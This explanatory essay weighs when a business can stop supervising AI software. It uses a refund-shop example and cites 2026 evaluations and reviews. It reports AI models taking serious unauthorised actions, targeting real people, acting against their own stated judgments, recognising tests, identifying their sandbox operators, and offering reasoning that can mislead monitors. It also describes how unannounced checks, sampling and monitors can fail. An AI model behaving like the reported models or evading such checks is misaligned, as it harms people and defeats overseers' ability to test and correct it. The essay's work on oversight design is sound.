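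Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 attempted the most serious unauthorised action in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. But the newer models were also much more likely to write that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The newer models may behave better or be better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much each explanation contributed.

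A test can also be too pessimistic, because a model that treats its situation as unreal may do things it would avoid in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the most serious action in 32% of runs, but in 89% it also wrote, correctly, that its tools' responses were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such conduct as important evidence, partly because some models have also written that they were in a simulation during real use. A supervisor should therefore give bad conduct in a test more weight than good conduct.

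Asking the software beforehand what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it. In simulated replays of the July incident, the researchers edited the model's notes to make it increasingly clear that its target was a real person. After enough edits, when questioned separately, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would do harm. But when it resumed the task with the same notes, it went ahead in every sample, even after 16 edits. Most of the other models showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions. The refund shop therefore can't rely on such answers the way Utrecht's medical school relies on its discussions with students.

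These experiments covered only cybersecurity tasks and relied partly on the models' written reasoning, which isn't a dependable account of how a model reaches a decision. Nobody knows how large such effects are in refund work. UK AISI considers finding out whether a model *will* misbehave a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it *can* do.

#### Unannounced checks

The shop can test whether the software behaves differently when it appears to be supervised by randomly labelling half its requests "awaiting approval" and half "automatic", while the payment system holds the money in both cases. The employee judges every decision without seeing the label. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 4%, the shop needs about 1,140 requests in each half, which takes more than two months. Comparing how often the software skips identity checks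 can take less time. If it skips 5% of them under one label and 10% under the other, about 430 requests in each half are enough.

This works only if the software can't detect that the payments are on hold, and such disguises can fail. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an experiment from April 2026 with an AI agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

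An easier method is to let the software decide real requests and have the employee choose afterwards which decisions to read, so that nothing distinguishes those decisions when the software makes them. As long as this sampling continues, the software never works without the possibility of a check, though this doesn't show what it would do if checking stopped altogether. Sampling can easily miss misbehaviour that depends on rare opportunities. If the software misbehaves in only one request in 10,000, this will happen about once a year, and a 5% sample has a one-in-20 chance of including it.

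### Three positions on withdrawing supervision

#### Withdraw on evidence, task by task

The best argument for withdrawing supervision task by task is that permanent supervision costs money and becomes less effective. An employee who has read thousands of correct decisions about late parcels is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and could be examining damage claims instead. Also, if withdrawing supervision from a task turns out to be a mistake, it affects only that kind of case.

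Anthropic applies similar reasoning to AI in general. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to think and behave. Anthropic writes there that it expects to let AIs do more on their own, step by step, as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers granting them irrevocable, high-stakes power a much larger step that calls for extreme caution. It also asks Claude to behave the same whether or not anyone is testing or observing it. If Claude always did so, the fourth premise would be true of it, but stating the aim is not evidence that training has achieved it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in finding its models trustworthy.

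Outside review can partly correct for that interest. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or training. They did not think the company's evidence was nearly enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

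If the refund software has never leaked the customer list because it can't open it, its clean record on leaks is no evidence of what it would do with access. Similarly, a model that is safe because it can't do much harm may stop being safe when it becomes more capable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of the tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year.

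METR's other reviews reached similar conclusions. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from two earlier Claude models was low. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the July 2026 models was also low, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

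Anyone who withdraws supervision based on evidence must assume that the four premises hold for the task, or that someone will notice in time if they stop holding. This is a modest assumption for refunds under $30 on late parcels, because the shop can afford the errors made before sampling reveals the problem.

#### Never withdraw where harm is severe and irreversible

No practical amount of testing can rule out a sufficiently rare failure. If that failure causes permanent harm, discovering afterwards that the supervised record was misleading doesn't help the people already harmed. The Utah physicians who opposed automated prescription renewals took a similar position. Anthropic's risk report also assesses irreversible threats separately from reversible ones.

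The case for permanent supervision depends on the supervisor catching severe errors. Suppose a mistake that costs $2 million happens once in 100,000 executions, an average loss of $20 per execution. A reviewer who catches 90% of such mistakes reduces the loss to $2. One as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, reduces it only to about $17.

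They must also assume that keeping supervision does less harm than ending it. A patient who runs out of blood pressure medicine while waiting for a physician's approval may be harmed. And somebody has to identify the severe actions in advance, which is difficult when the harm comes from repeating a minor action many times. One wrong $30 refund is trivial, but software that issues 100,000 of them overnight could bankrupt a shop.

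Where possible, it is better to make the severe action impossible than to rely on someone refusing it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

#### End approval of single actions, but keep monitoring and the power to stop

The automated check in Anthropic's experiment did much better than the testers, so it makes sense to have such checks review single actions, and to have people review random samples and unusual patterns and decide whether to stop the software. Monitoring also keeps producing evidence after approval ends, so the shop doesn't have to make a final decision about whether the software can be left alone.

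The weak point is the assumption that the monitor will recognise trouble. Mythos 5 often justified its actions with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor. After a similar incident at Anthropic, the company found that its monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it seem acceptable. But Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the UK AISI incident immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Monitors should therefore compare actions with permissions and not rely on the model's explanations.

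Being able to stop the software helps only if there is time to do it. If a fault makes the refund software pay every claim, and about 50 claims of $50 arrive each day, a day's delay costs at most about $2,500. If attackers can submit 1,000 such claims a minute, a ten-minute delay costs $500,000. A daily payment limit of $5,000 would give the shop time to react. Someone must also have the authority to stop the software and be willing to do so when customers are waiting.

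The shop can follow all three positions for different tasks. It can let the software refund late parcels without approval, monitor small damage claims under a daily limit, and never give the software access to the customer list. The real disagreement is about cases such as large claims and prescription renewals, where errors are serious but permanent supervision also causes harm. Before deciding on these, the delegator needs to measure what share of errors the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches few, continued approval offers little protection, and the delegator must choose between improving the review, using another safeguard and taking the task back. If the supervisor catches most, the delivered results may be good mainly because of the supervision the delegator is thinking of ending.
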